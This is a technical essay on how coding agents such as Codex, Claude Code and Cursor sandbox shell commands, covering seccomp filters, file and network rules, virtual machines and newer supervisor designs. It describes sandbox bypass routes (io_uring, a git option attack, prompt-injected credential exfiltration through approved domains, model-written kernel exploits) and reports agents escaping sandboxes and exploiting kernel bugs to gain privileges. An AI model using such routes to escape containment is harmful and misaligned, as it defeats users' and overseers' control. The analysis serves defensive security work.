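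| System call | What it does | Renderer | Codex, network off |
|---|---|---|---|
| `openat` | Opens a file | Error | Permitted |
| `execve` | Starts a program | Error | Permitted |
| `clone` | Creates a thread or process | Threads only | Permitted |
| `mount` | Attaches a file system | Crash | Permitted, but the kernel checks privileges |
| `socket` | Creates a socket | Error | Local sockets only |
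| `connect` | Connects a socket | Error | Error |
| `shutdown` | Ends a connection | Permitted | Error |
| `ptrace` | Controls another process | Crash | Error |

Codex is stricter than Chromium about `shutdown`, `sendto`, `getsockopt` and `setsockopt`. Chromium lets a renderer use the last three with certain arguments. Renderers talk to Chromium's other processes over sockets, so Chromium's developers had to decide which socket calls to allow one by one. Codex's developers seem to have started by blocking nearly all socket calls.

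Codex's filter returns `EPERM` for every call it refuses. Chromium's careful use of `ENOSYS` is less necessary here, because Codex's filter permits `clone3`, `statx` and almost every other new call the C library might try.

Codex's seccomp filter is mainly there to restrict network access. If the user gives commands full network access without a proxy, Codex installs no seccomp filter, and `ptrace` and `io_uring` become available again. A filter meant to protect the kernel from hostile programs would stay in place, since those programs can attack the kernel with or without a network connection.

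### How the filter changed

OpenAI's developers have both tightened and loosened the list. In August 2025 they permitted `recvfrom` for `cargo clippy`, and the line that blocked it is still in the source code as a comment. In December 2025 they also permitted `sendmsg` and `recvmsg` because a tool that runs Bash in a read-only sandbox needed them.

The change description in *codex-linux-sandbox* argues that the system call is the wrong place for the security boundary, and that a sandbox should instead keep a program from getting a dangerous file descriptor. Chromium's developers rely on the same idea for renderers.

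They also seem to argue that the change gave programs nothing new, because programs could already use `send` and `recv`. On x86-64, a sandboxed program could use `recv` but not `send`. Linux has no separate system calls for these two functions there, so the C library implements `send` with `sendto`, which the filter refuses, and `recv` with `recvfrom`, which it permits.

The conclusion mostly holds despite this mistake, because a program can send data over a connected socket with `write`. But unlike `write`, `sendmsg` also accepts a destination address, so a program should now be able to create a local socket and send a single message to a service such as the system log without calling `connect`. This new ability is probably a small risk.

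Codex's developers blocked `io_uring` in early 2026. Before that, a program on a recent enough kernel could have used the `io_uring` queue to create an internet socket and connect it without either request passing through the system-call filter. The filter was probably all that kept most commands off the network at the time, because Codex still used Landlock by default, with rules only for files. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* dates the switch to bubblewrap to version 0.115.

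The gap shows how a denylist can fail. `io_uring` had been in Linux since 2019, years before Codex existed, but the developers had not listed it. When they blocked too much, somebody noticed because `cargo clippy` and the Bash tool stopped working. Leaving `io_uring` open broke nothing, so there was no such failure to alert them.

In April 2026, Codex also began refusing `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev`. By then it had helper processes inside the sandbox to carry traffic to a proxy. These helpers run as the same user as the agent's commands, so a malicious command might have used the two calls to read or change their memory.

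### Codex's rules for files

By default, a command in Codex can read almost any file its user can, but can write only in the workspace and in temporary directories such as `/tmp`. In outline, Codex sets this up on Linux as follows:

1. Bubblewrap makes the whole disk visible but read-only.
2. It makes the workspace and the temporary directories writable.
3. It makes certain directories inside the workspace read-only again.
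4. It puts the command in new user and process namespaces. If the network is off, it also creates an empty network namespace.
5. Codex's helper program, now running inside those namespaces, turns on `no_new_privs`, installs the seccomp filter and starts the command.

The filter comes last partly because on some systems bubblewrap is a set-user-ID program that needs root privileges to create the namespaces, and `no_new_privs` would stop it from gaining them.

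The protected directories are `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex`. Protecting `.git` keeps commands from planting git hooks. The `.codex` directory can contain the project's Codex settings, which a command might otherwise change to loosen the sandbox for a later session.

Codex protects all of `.git`, so there is no need to decide which files in it are dangerous. But git has to write there to record a commit, so `git commit` fails inside the sandbox. The agent then has to ask the user for permission to run it outside, or leave the commit to the user.

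Until March 2026, if a project had no `.codex` directory, a command could get around the directory's protection by creating one. *codex-linux-sandbox* records that the developers closed this "first-write hole". Bubblewrap now blocks a missing protected path by mounting `/dev/null`, a special file that discards anything written to it, where the path would begin.

Codex users can make a project writable, hide one directory in it, and make a subdirectory of the hidden directory writable again, because Codex applies the more specific rule last. They can also hide every file that matches a pattern, such as any name ending in `.env`. On Linux, Codex searches the project for these files before it starts the sandbox, so a command can presumably still see a matching file that is created while it runs.

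The default rules don't hide the user's SSH key, so a malicious package can read it. The sandbox relies on the network rules to keep the package from sending the key anywhere.

### Codex's rules for the network

Commands have no network access by default, so in the earlier session the agent would need approval to clone the project from a server and install its packages with npm. It could compile the program without approval, but the debugger would fail because the filter blocks `ptrace`.

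The user can turn on network access. According to OpenAI, commands can then connect anywhere unless the user also turns on a proxy, which is off by default. The proxy starts with an empty list of permitted domains. A rule for `*.example.com` covers `api.example.com` but not `example.com`, and a rule that denies a domain overrides any rule that allows it. The proxy also blocks domain names that resolve to addresses on the user's own machine or private network, unless the user explicitly allows them.

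On Linux, a command that uses the proxy still runs in an empty network namespace, so it can't reach the proxy directly. When npm downloads a package, for example, it connects to a port inside the namespace where one of Codex's helpers is listening. That helper passes the data through a local socket to a second helper outside the sandbox, which connects to the proxy.

In this mode Codex almost reverses its rule for sockets. It permits internet sockets, which can reach only other programs in the same namespace, including the helper. It refuses new local sockets because a program could use one to reach a service outside the sandbox, so the helpers have to create their local sockets before the filter takes effect.

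The filter for proxied traffic allows `connect`, `bind` and `listen`, so the web application's tests should be able to start their server. But it blocks the creation of local socket pairs, which `cargo clippy` has used to manage the processes it starts. If it still needs them, it will probably fail under this filter.

### Claude Code and Cursor

Claude Code's sandbox has similar defaults. According to its documentation, commands can read the whole computer except certain denied directories, and can write to the current directory and its subdirectories. They reach the internet through a proxy, and when a command tries to connect to a new domain, Claude Code normally asks the user for permission.

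The user has to turn this sandbox on. It covers shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files follow separate permission rules.

An open-source program called the sandbox runtime confines the commands, and other agents can use it too. It relies on bubblewrap on Linux and Seatbelt on macOS. On Linux, as with Codex, traffic to the proxy leaves the sandbox through a local socket. The runtime uses seccomp only for an optional filter that blocks other local sockets, which the namespaces don't block.

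Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)* lists paths that the runtime protects regardless of the user's settings, including shell startup files, git hooks, git configuration, and code editor settings. Codex makes all of `.git` read-only, but the runtime protects only the parts that can trigger other commands. An agent should therefore be able to commit inside Claude Code's sandbox, although git commands that change the configuration will fail.

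The documentation says that some tools, including `docker` and `watchman`, a program that watches files for changes, don't work in the sandbox at all. This is probably because both normally talk to a background service through a local socket. A user can list `docker` as a command that always runs outside the sandbox. For the test runner Jest, which can use `watchman`, Anthropic suggests an option that turns `watchman` off.

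Claude Code can also run commands outside its sandbox. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model may retry it with a parameter named `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`. The retry goes through the ordinary permission process, so the user normally has to approve it. Administrators can turn off these retries. If the sandbox fails to start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it, but administrators can set it to block them instead.

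Cursor's developers chose a sandbox over a very granular allowlist of commands. Such a list might permit `git status` automatically but require approval for `git push`. This kind of list matches the text of a command, so it works poorly for `npm test`, whose effects depend on the project.

Cursor still keeps an allowlist as a fallback. Users reported in a Cursor forum thread, *Sandbox is unavailable. Falling back to allowlist mode for this session*, that the sandbox would not start on their Macs. Cursor's staff called this a known issue and said the allowlist should still work for approving commands, though without full isolation. The same agent can therefore enforce different rules on two machines.

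### An allowlist on macOS

On macOS, Codex uses an allowlist. Agent Safehouse's *OpenAI Codex CLI* (2026), an analysis of the agent's source code, quotes the start of Codex's Seatbelt profile, which denies everything by default and then lists what programs may do. They can start other programs, send signals within the sandbox and read some facts about the machine, such as how much memory it has. Another rule lets them write in the workspace, except in `.git` and `.codex`.

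The profile began as a copy or adaptation of Chrome's. In August 2025, *Fix MacOS multiprocessing by relaxing sandbox* (Hao, 2025) added a rule to it under the comment "Added on top of Chrome profile". According to Chromium's documentation, all of the browser's own Seatbelt profiles also deny everything by default.

Chromium's documentation also includes an example profile that permits individual system calls by number. The parts of Codex's profile that Agent Safehouse quotes list only broader operations, such as reading files or starting a process, each of which may cover several system calls. The profile is still an allowlist applied to an open-ended process tree, and several ordinary tools have failed because of it.

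Hao added one rule to the profile to fix a failure in Python. A short script that started a second process and shared a lock with it had failed with "Operation not permitted", because the profile did not allow the kind of semaphore Python uses for such locks. After asking ChatGPT, Hao thought it was safe to loosen the profile, but asked the reviewers to look closely.

The compiler for the Mojo programming language requests the sizes of two of the processor's memory caches from macOS when it starts, and it crashed when Codex's profile blocked those requests. The cause was not obvious because the crash appeared to come from the compiler's crash reporter. Wibking, in *Mojo compiler crashes inside Codex sandbox on macOS*, found that Codex had no setting to permit the two requests. Wibking made a modified copy of Codex that allowed them, and could then use the compiler without approving each run.

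A missing entry can stop the shell itself. In *Sandbox fails to initialize for zsh on macOS 26 Tahoe (darwin25)*, a Cursor user reported that every sandboxed command failed without printing anything. The user traced this to zsh, the default shell on macOS, which queries several hardware details when it starts. Under a minimal sandbox profile that did not permit these queries, zsh exited before running a command, while bash worked normally.

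Cursor's staff confirmed the result with the minimal profile. But Cursor's real profile permits more requests, and zsh worked when they tested it, so they suspected that something else had caused this user's problem. The user later found that the problem had gone away. The test shows that one unlisted request can stop a shell, but not that this happened in Cursor. Before the problem went away, the staff had suggested turning the sandbox off.

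Many refusals do no harm. Codex has a debugging option that lists what the sandbox refused, and *Codex CLI* gives an example in which bash tries to write a file in the home directory. Only one of the four entries listed is for the forbidden file. The others include a request for a system limit on user groups, which bash evidently did not need. A developer therefore has to work out which refusal caused the failure.

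These cases support the argument that nobody can list in advance what a shell's programs will need. They also suggest that an allowlist of broad operations is manageable for a coding agent, since the fixes to the profile were only a line or two long. A list of individual system calls would probably need many more fixes.

### Agents without a sandbox

Many coding agents have no operating system sandbox of their own. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven agents. Codex and Gemini CLI, Google's agent, have sandboxes for Linux, macOS and Windows, and Claude Code has an optional sandbox. OpenHands and Mini-SWE-Agent can run commands in containers or similar environments.

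Hermes, from Nous Research, can also send commands to a container or another machine, but it does not isolate commands it runs on the user's own machine. The remaining five agents (Mistral Vibe, Pi, OpenCode, Aider and OpenClaw) have no built-in sandbox. None of the agents in the researchers' comparison relies on a short list of system calls.

The work required to build a native sandbox partly explains why some agents lack one. Barbaste and colleagues estimate that it takes several thousand lines of code, and rate Codex's sandbox as the most serious in the group. But a project's size does not predict whether it has one. Hermes has about 642,000 lines of code and OpenCode about 578,000, and neither has a native sandbox. OpenCode's developers focused on examining commands instead, while Hermes's developers focused on malicious content, for example by scanning the files the agent reads for text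 meant to hijack the model.

Hermes also undoes common ways of disguising commands, then checks each command against 47 patterns for dangerous ones. It refuses a dozen kinds of command, such as one that deletes the whole disk, even if the user has turned off approvals. OpenCode parses each command to find the files it names, and asks the user before touching anything outside the project. It permits nearly everything within the project by default.

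Such checks can catch mistakes, and they need no support from the kernel. But they rely on the text of a command before it runs. If the agent writes a program that deletes the user's photographs and then runs it under a harmless name, the command that starts it contains no dangerous pattern.

Pi's developers left out a sandbox on purpose, arguing that a partial one "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". By default, Pi's tools run with all of the user's permissions, though a user can add Anthropic's sandbox runtime or a small virtual machine as an extension.

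A user who sees the word "sandbox" may assume that private files are safe when the agent can still read them. That is a reasonable worry, but it is a better reason to describe a sandbox accurately than to have none. Even a sandbox whose only rule is to block writes outside the workspace would stop a mistaken command from deleting the user's other files.

Before it runs a command, Gemini CLI also removes environment variables whose names contain words such as `TOKEN` or `SECRET`, a protection that does not depend on system calls or file paths. Environment variables are named pieces of text that a process passes to the programs it starts, and they often contain passwords and access keys. Sandbox rules for files would not protect these passwords and keys, because the command would already have them in its memory.

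### Permission prompts

Claude Code could originally read files freely but needed the user's approval before writing a file, running most commands or using the network. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's engineers concluded that people pay less attention to each request as they see more of them.

A high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless, because most commands that an agent proposes are harmless and a careful user would approve most of them too. How often users approved dangerous commands would be a more useful measure.

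With the sandbox on, Claude Code can run a command without asking as long as the command stays within the sandbox's limits. Anthropic found that this reduced permission requests by 84 percent in use inside the company (*Beyond permission prompts*, 2025), though its employees may work differently from other programmers.

If both percentages applied to the same 100 permission requests, users would have refused about seven. The sandbox would remove 84 of the requests, at least 77 of which users would have approved anyway. Up to seven commands that users would have refused could then run without asking for approval, and the sandbox would have to limit any damage.

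The reduction therefore measures convenience more directly than safety. Convenience still affects safety, because people tend to turn off a sandbox that interrupts them too often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", since each new capability needs configuring.

Both companies have also started letting a model handle some of the remaining requests. Claude Code has an automatic mode that approves actions it judges safe. In Codex, a separate reviewer agent can decide whether a command may leave the sandbox or use the network. It checks for signs that the command would steal data, look for passwords or destroy files. If the review fails or times out, the command does not run. The reviewer does not examine commands that stay inside the sandbox, so only the file and network rules restrict those.

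## What the coarser rules leave exposed

Even with the network off, a malicious package in Codex's sandbox can make over three times as many different system calls as a renderer, and it can read almost any file its user can. The longer list therefore does less to shrink the kernel attack surface and limit the process's authority, which are the two purposes of a filter.

### The kernel code within reach

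The number of permitted calls is only a rough measure of how much kernel code a program can reach. `getpid` runs a few lines of code, but `socket` runs different code for each kind of socket. Codex's filter probably protects more of the kernel than its 21 restricted calls suggest, because a program limited to local sockets can't reach much of the code for network protocols, packet filtering and encryption.

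`io_uring` has only three system calls, but they give access to a great deal of kernel code. A program that reads a thousand small files normally makes several system calls for each one. With `io_uring`, the program shares two queues with the kernel. It writes a batch of requests, such as "open this file" or "read from this connection", into the first queue, and the kernel puts the results in the second. One system call can submit the whole batch, which makes some databases and servers faster. These requests can do much of what ordinary system calls do with files and sockets, but the kernel handles them with newer code.

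Google pays researchers who demonstrate working exploits against the Linux kernel. In June 2023, Google (2023) reported that 60 percent of the past year's submissions had exploited `io_uring`. It had paid about $1 million for these, out of $1.8 million paid since the program began in 2020. Every submission that defeated Google's experimental defenses also used `io_uring`.

These figures come from a small sample: *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring* (Koczka, 2023) covers only 42 exploits. Researchers looking for rewards also tend to search where others have just found bugs, so `io_uring` may not have contained 60 percent of the kernel's exploitable bugs. Its record was still remarkable for a component only four years old. Google decided that `io_uring` was "safe only for use by trusted components". According to Phoronix's *Google Limiting IO_uring Use Due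 To Security Vulnerabilities*, Google disabled it in ChromeOS, used a seccomp filter to block Android apps from using it, and was working on disabling it by default in one of its container services.

Docker's default profile blocks `io_uring`, and Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10 ships with it turned off, according to Red Hat's *mark io_uring tech preview*. Ubuntu leaves it on, according to trackr.live's *io_uring Reads Your Files and Opens Sockets Without Calling the Syscalls*. On an ordinary Ubuntu laptop, the agent's sandbox must therefore block `io_uring` itself. Codex does so when the network is off, but Landstrip does not.

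Linux added the three `io_uring` system calls in 2019. They were not on Chromium's allowlist, so the filter blocked them in renderers from the start. Chromium's developers did not have to know that `io_uring` existed or predict that it would have so many bugs.

A seccomp filter cannot read the requests queued in `io_uring`, so it can block them only by refusing `io_uring` entirely. Axboe, who maintains `io_uring`, acknowledged this gap in *Per-task io_uring opcode restrictions* (2026). Linux 7.0 added separate filters for `io_uring`, which Axboe describes in *[GIT PULL] io_uring cBPF filter support* (2026). The kernel runs these filters after copying a request's details into its own memory, so another thread cannot change those details after the check. Unlike seccomp, the filters can therefore examine some options that a program passes through a pointer, including some for `openat2`. Child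 processes inherit the filters, and later filters can only tighten the rules.

These filters are new, and the Linux kernel's October 2026 change history includes a fix for a case where they did not fully apply. They also do more to limit what a program can do with `io_uring` than to protect the kernel from bugs in it. The simplest choice for a coding agent is still to block `io_uring`, since most development tools probably work without it.

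### How much a kernel exploit costs

Writing a kernel exploit used to take a skilled person days or weeks, so a long list of permitted calls mattered mainly to people a capable attacker might target. In 2026, language models made it possible to write such exploits with much less effort.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., April 2026) describes tests of a new Anthropic model. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 known memory bugs in the Linux kernel from 2024 and 2025, and it picked out 40 that looked exploitable. For each of these, they asked it to write an exploit that would turn an ordinary user into an administrator. More than half of the attempts succeeded. The model also found new bugs, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four of them into a working exploit.

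The model did much worse at attacking Linux from another machine. It found many bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but even after several thousand scans it could not exploit any of them. A malicious package does not need a remote exploit, because it is already running on the user's machine.

In November, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported on an automated system that finds such bugs, verifies them and writes patches. In one run, which cost $1.2 million, it found 948 bugs in Linux that could give an ordinary user administrator rights. *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026) puts the cost at roughly $1,280 per bug, including a working exploit. The patches should make Linux safer, but machines will remain exposed until they receive them.

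Rajagopalan and colleagues' filters for servers, which were about as short as a renderer's, blocked 36 to 78 percent of the kernel vulnerabilities in their study. At the same rates, a filter of that length might have blocked roughly 340 to 740 of the 948 bugs, leaving at least 200 within reach. This is only a guess, since the servers were different programs and the vulnerabilities were older.

In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests, the researchers and the model built a web page that could take over the kernel of a visitor's operating system despite the browser's short allowlist. The attack had to exploit the browser and escape its sandbox before it could reach the kernel. A malicious package in an agent's sandbox can attack the kernel directly, with many more system calls available to it.

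The agent itself may also be the attacker. Anthropic has seen its models escape a sandbox to finish an assigned task. *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company's Own Systems* (Kovacs, August 2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had used a kernel bug to gain extra privileges on the company's machines.

### Data that leaves by a permitted route

An attacker who only wants the user's files may not need to exploit a bug. Codex and Claude Code let commands read most of the disk by default, so the network rules are almost the only thing keeping secrets on the machine.

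In February 2026, Anthropic tested how much protection the model itself would provide. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup instructions but included a request to read a file of cloud credentials and send the contents to an outside server. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model had little reason to be suspicious, because the request came from its own user. Anthropic concluded that the only reliable defense was to keep the file out of reach and block the connection.

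Blocking connections to unknown servers does not prevent data theft if an approved server will also accept the data. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. Cowork had to contact Anthropic's servers, so their address was on its list of permitted domains. Outside researchers showed that a document with hidden instructions could make the agent upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the files through because their destination was approved. Apostol (2026) reported the problem that January in *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

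Because permitting a domain permits everything a program can do there, Anthropic now suggests treating each entry in a domain allowlist as a "capability grant", having previously thought of the list as a filter on destinations. The npm registry, for example, accepts new packages as well as serving existing ones, so a rule that lets an agent install packages may also let it publish one containing the user's files.

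A domain allowlist has much the same weakness as a system-call allowlist. Each entry permits both harmful and harmless uses, so something else has to examine each request.

Anthropic's repair for its own servers is a new proxy inside the virtual machine that reads each request and passes it on only if it carries the token issued for that session, so a request that uses an attacker's account fails. The check has to happen on the user's side because the attacker's request looks like any other customer's to Anthropic's servers. Chromium's network process is in a similar position when it checks requests from a renderer. Anthropic could write a precise rule because it runs the service and knows what a proper request looks like, but an agent's developers would need a separate rule for every other service the agent uses.

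### Which loss matters more

In Anthropic's experience, the wide authority has caused more trouble than the wide kernel interface. The company reports that seccomp, gVisor and the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) have been dependable, while its own proxy failed. Attackers have been testing the first three for years. Three of the vulnerabilities reported in Claude Code between mid-2025 and January 2026 were also in Anthropic's own code, which acted on a project's settings before the user had agreed to trust the project.

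This is limited evidence because it is one company's account of its own products and can include only the failures that somebody noticed. Two of the three products also do not expose the host's kernel directly to the agent's commands. Claude.ai runs Claude's code in gVisor, and Cowork uses a virtual machine. Their record is therefore little evidence of how well an ordinary Linux kernel would hold up behind Claude Code's sandbox, which does expose it.

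In July 2026, security researchers showed that an agent could escape Cowork's virtual machine on a Mac, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*. A bug in the virtual machine's Linux kernel gave the agent administrator rights there. The hypervisor apparently worked as designed, but the virtual machine had access to far more of the Mac's disk than it needed, so the agent could then reach the user's other files.

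For someone using an agent on a personal laptop, the agent's wide authority is probably the more common danger, since misusing it requires no bug. A kernel exploit is less likely but more serious, because an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore every rule about files and network destinations. It is more serious still on a shared server, where it exposes everyone's work. As exploits become easier to develop, it gets harder to treat the kernel as the safe part of the sandbox.

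### Giving the shell another kernel

The argument against a short list depends on the shell's system calls going to the host's kernel, the one that runs the user's machine. A sandbox can instead give the shell a different kernel to call. The shell can then make any system call, while the host receives only a few kinds of request.

gVisor does this with an ordinary program that behaves like a Linux kernel. When a compiler in gVisor calls `openat`, gVisor receives the call, finds the file in its own view of the file system and returns a descriptor. A call to `mount` changes only that view. gVisor sometimes needs help from the host, for example to get memory or read data from a real file, but it uses a much smaller set of system calls for this. gVisor is also a fixed program, whose developers know all its code, so they can write a short seccomp filter for it.

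A virtual machine goes further and runs a complete second kernel, the guest kernel, which receives all the shell's system calls. To save data or send a message, the guest kernel uses a disk or network card, or other hardware, that a program on the host simulates. This program, the virtual machine monitor, is a fixed program too, and on Linux its developers can give it a short filter. Firecracker, a monitor that Amazon developed for its cloud services, has one by default.

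| Sandbox | What handles a command's system calls | What an attacker must break to control the host |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on Linux, network off | The host kernel | The host kernel, through about 350 calls |
| gVisor | gVisor | gVisor, then usually the host kernel through gVisor's short list |
| Virtual machine | The guest kernel | The monitor or the hypervisor, often after the guest kernel |

Docker's default profile did not block Copy Fail, a bug in the kernel's encryption code. A researcher found the bug with the help of AI analysis, according to the University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026). Bugcrowd, a company that coordinates searches for security bugs, says Firecracker and gVisor were not affected because programs inside them do not share the host's kernel.

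A smaller interface can still have bugs. Carlini and colleagues' model found one in a virtual machine monitor that let a guest write to the host program's memory. The bug could have crashed the monitor, but the model failed to turn it into a working escape.

For the user, the main practical difference is that a virtual machine starts with none of their files. Someone has to choose what to share, whereas Codex and Claude Code let the agent read nearly everything unless the user hides it. Cowork can share a folder as read-only, with writing allowed, or with writing but not deleting allowed. A mount namespace can't enforce the last of these. The virtual machine's separate kernel protects the host's kernel, but it doesn't restrict more precisely what the agent may do, so the agent can still misuse a shared folder or any permitted network destination.

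A virtual machine also brings new problems. At first, Anthropic ran all of Cowork inside one, so users could do nothing if it failed to start. The company later moved the part that talks to the model outside and kept only code execution inside. Some companies also complained that their security software could not monitor what was happening in the virtual machine. gVisor's drawbacks are that it does not support everything Linux does and that system calls through it are generally slower.

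### SideKernel

Many programmers do not use any sandbox. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) surveyed 68 people who use coding agents. Of these, 26 used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never tried one, including 21 who had never considered it. A third of the 68 worked in security, so Prasakis expects sandboxes to be less common among programmers in general. Current and former users most often complained about setting everything up again, getting network ports to work and sharing files.

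SideKernel, a prototype that Prasakis built and intends to make open source, is meant to make a virtual machine convenient enough for a coding agent on a Mac. It uses Apple's virtualization software and a small Linux kernel. Typing `sidekernel` in a project directory starts a virtual machine that can access that directory but not the rest of the disk. If the agent needs another file, it has to ask the user, who approves the request on the Mac. A proxy outside the virtual machine adds the user's Claude credentials to outgoing requests, so the credentials don't have to be stored inside.

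The session described earlier should be easier with SideKernel than under Codex's default rules. The test server can listen on a port, and SideKernel automatically makes that port available on the Mac, so the user can open the page in an ordinary browser. The design doesn't prevent a debugger from using `ptrace` or Chromium from building its own sandbox, since both deal with the guest kernel. However, a malicious program can also use the automatic port forwarding to open a port on the Mac.

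Prasakis compared SideKernel with four similar products on 23 tests, each of which asked whether a product had a particular feature:

| Product | File sharing (9 tests) | Networking (5) | Setup (9) | Total (23) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SideKernel | 8 | 3 | 8 | 19 |
| Docker Sandboxes | 6 | 5 | 8 | 19 |
| Microsandbox | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Shuru | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| SmolVM | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |

SideKernel's high score is not very surprising, since Prasakis used the same survey to build it and to choose the tests. The tests don't measure speed or how well each product resists attack. All five products failed one test that matters for programming: when someone edited a shared file on the Mac, programs in the virtual machine received no notification. A test runner that waits for such notifications might miss the change.

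SideKernel's network rules are coarser than Codex's. The user can either allow all connections or block everything except Anthropic's servers, which the agent needs to reach its model. Files left Cowork through those same servers, and none of the 23 tests checks whether SideKernel would stop the same kind of upload. Users cannot yet allow just a package registry as well, so installing packages requires allowing all connections.

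Prasakis argues that SideKernel is secure because of its architecture, but nobody has formally reviewed the code. The agent can still read, change or delete anything in the project directory. The virtual machine runs Linux, so programmers cannot test Mac applications in it.

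## Attempts to make the rules finer again

Several projects try to give the shell narrower rules, instead of another kernel, without first listing every program it will run. They give each command its own profile, let a supervisor decide what to allow while a command is running, or run the command on a copy of the user's files and then decide whether to keep the result.

### A profile for each command

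In the session described earlier, the download and the package installation needed the internet, but the compiler did not. If each command had its own profile, `npm install` could reach the package registry while the compiler had no network access. A profile could also include a short seccomp list. For git, the agent's software could start from the 82 system calls that Canella and colleagues derived from git's source code.

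To choose a profile, the agent's software has to work out what a command will do, which is hard to tell from the command's text. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists `make CC=clang` among the commands that go through the ordinary permission process even when the sandbox is on. `CC=` sets the compiler that `make` runs, but it could name any other program.

Even a git command that looks harmless can be dangerous. One agent's allowlist permitted `git show`, which displays a past change. An attacker got the agent to add the `--output` option, which writes the result to a file, and used it to overwrite `.git/config`. The next `git diff` ran a program named in the new configuration. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) traces many such attacks to the same mistake of approving a name, such as a path or a command, before a later step determines which file or program the name leads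 to.

Commey's prototype for macOS, Zero-Trust Agent Cells, confines the agent's own process about as tightly as Chromium confines a renderer. That process cannot read the project, connect to the network or start a program, so it must send these requests to a broker outside the sandbox. Strict rules can work here because the agent's software, unlike its shell, is a fixed program.

When the agent asks to run a program, the broker generates a Seatbelt profile for that program. The program can read system libraries, its own toolchain and the project. It can write to the project and a temporary directory, except for protected paths such as `.git`. It has no network access and cannot start other processes.

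The broker also checks the arguments to git. It permits subcommands such as `status` and `diff`, asks the user about `commit` and `push`, and refuses 14 options that can write files, run programs or select another repository. Git accepts shortened option names, so the broker has to refuse the shortened forms of those 14 as well.

Commey tried 74 attacks, including replays of ten publicly disclosed incidents. An allowlist and a typical command sandbox together let 56 of them succeed. The prototype let two succeed, both of which hid a secret in traffic to a permitted server, and held another 14 for the user to review. These are good results, but Commey designed both the defense and the attacks, and an outsider might have found other attacks that worked.

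The prototype completed 43 of 46 harmless operations but only four of seven longer workflows. The ban on new processes is a likely reason, since it would stop GCC from running its assembler, for example, and npm from starting a test runner. But a profile for `npm test` that permitted new processes would have to allow about as much as a profile for a shell. Checking arguments does not help with an interpreter such as Python, because the interpreter will run any program it receives.

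The model can also choose a different command: if the rules forbid `curl`, a common download tool, it can download the file with a few lines of Python. Wang and Zheng make the same point about malicious code, which can rename a tool or contain its own version. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) found in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* that the same written instructions can lead an agent to different tools depending on the model and the context. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) lists fifteen routes by which a file that only the compiler should read could reach the agent. Rules about commands and rules about paths cover different routes.

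Separate profiles therefore do little to protect the kernel. All the commands share it, so an attacker needs only one command that is allowed many system calls, and a coding agent nearly always has one for running the project's tests.

Per-command profiles limit what each command can do. For example, a compiler with no network access cannot send the user's SSH key anywhere. But commands can pass data to each other through files. A malicious build script could copy a private file into the project, and a later command with network access could upload it, without either command breaking the rules of its own profile.

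Commey's prototype also added 8.5 to 18.4 milliseconds to each program measured, and *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) estimates that sandbox profiles in general add tens of milliseconds per command. It warns that tools with their own sandbox, such as Chromium, fail inside the agent's sandbox, so the user has to approve running them outside it.

### Seccomp user notification

A profile has to be ready before the command starts. With seccomp's notify result, which Landstrip uses, a supervisor can decide while the command is running. The supervisor is an ordinary process, so it can follow pointers, which a filter cannot. According to the Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)*, a request to open `src/main.rs` would go roughly as follows:

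1. Before the compiler starts, its process installs a filter that returns the notify result for `openat`. The kernel gives the process a special file descriptor, and the supervisor obtains a copy of it.
2. The compiler calls `openat`. The kernel puts the calling thread to sleep without opening anything, and sends a notification to that descriptor.
3. The supervisor reads the notification, which contains the filter's 64-byte record, the thread's number and an identifier for the request.
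4. The supervisor uses the address in the record to read the path from the compiler's memory.
5. It asks the kernel whether the request is still waiting. If the compiler has exited, Linux may have given the same thread number to another process, and the supervisor may have read the wrong memory.
6. The supervisor returns an error, opens the file itself and gives the compiler the descriptor, or tells the kernel to continue with the original call.

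The last option, continuing the call, brings back the race that seccomp's designers had avoided by preventing filters from dereferencing pointers. The kernel reads the path from memory again, and another thread may have replaced it since the supervisor approved it.

The Linux man-pages therefore state that this mechanism "must not be used to make security policy decisions". A supervisor should let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism would block a harmful version of it. Landstrip's supervisor lets `openat` continue after checking the path, so its finer file rules may be open to this race wherever Landlock does not also enforce them.

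If the supervisor instead carries out the operation using its own copy of the arguments, later changes to the program's memory have no effect. This is safer but takes more work, because the supervisor has to reproduce what the kernel would have done.

### Sandlock

Sandlock mostly avoids the race by not using the supervisor to check paths. Landlock enforces the file rules, which are known before the command starts, and a seccomp filter denies some system calls outright. The supervisor handles only decisions that depend on what happens at run time. Sandlock denies any call that it cannot decide on without a race.

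For `connect`, the supervisor makes the connection itself, as Landstrip's does, so the kernel never goes back to the program's memory for the address.

`execve` is harder because the new program has to replace the process that made the call, so the supervisor must let the kernel continue the call. Before reading the arguments, the supervisor uses `ptrace` to stop every other thread and process that could change them. If it cannot stop them all, the call fails with `EPERM`.

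The agent's software can watch `execve` and tighten the rules partway through a command. Suppose one command installs packages, which requires network access, and then runs tests that may not need it. When the test runner starts, the software can withdraw network access for the rest of the run. This would not stop a malicious installation script, which would already have had network access while it ran.

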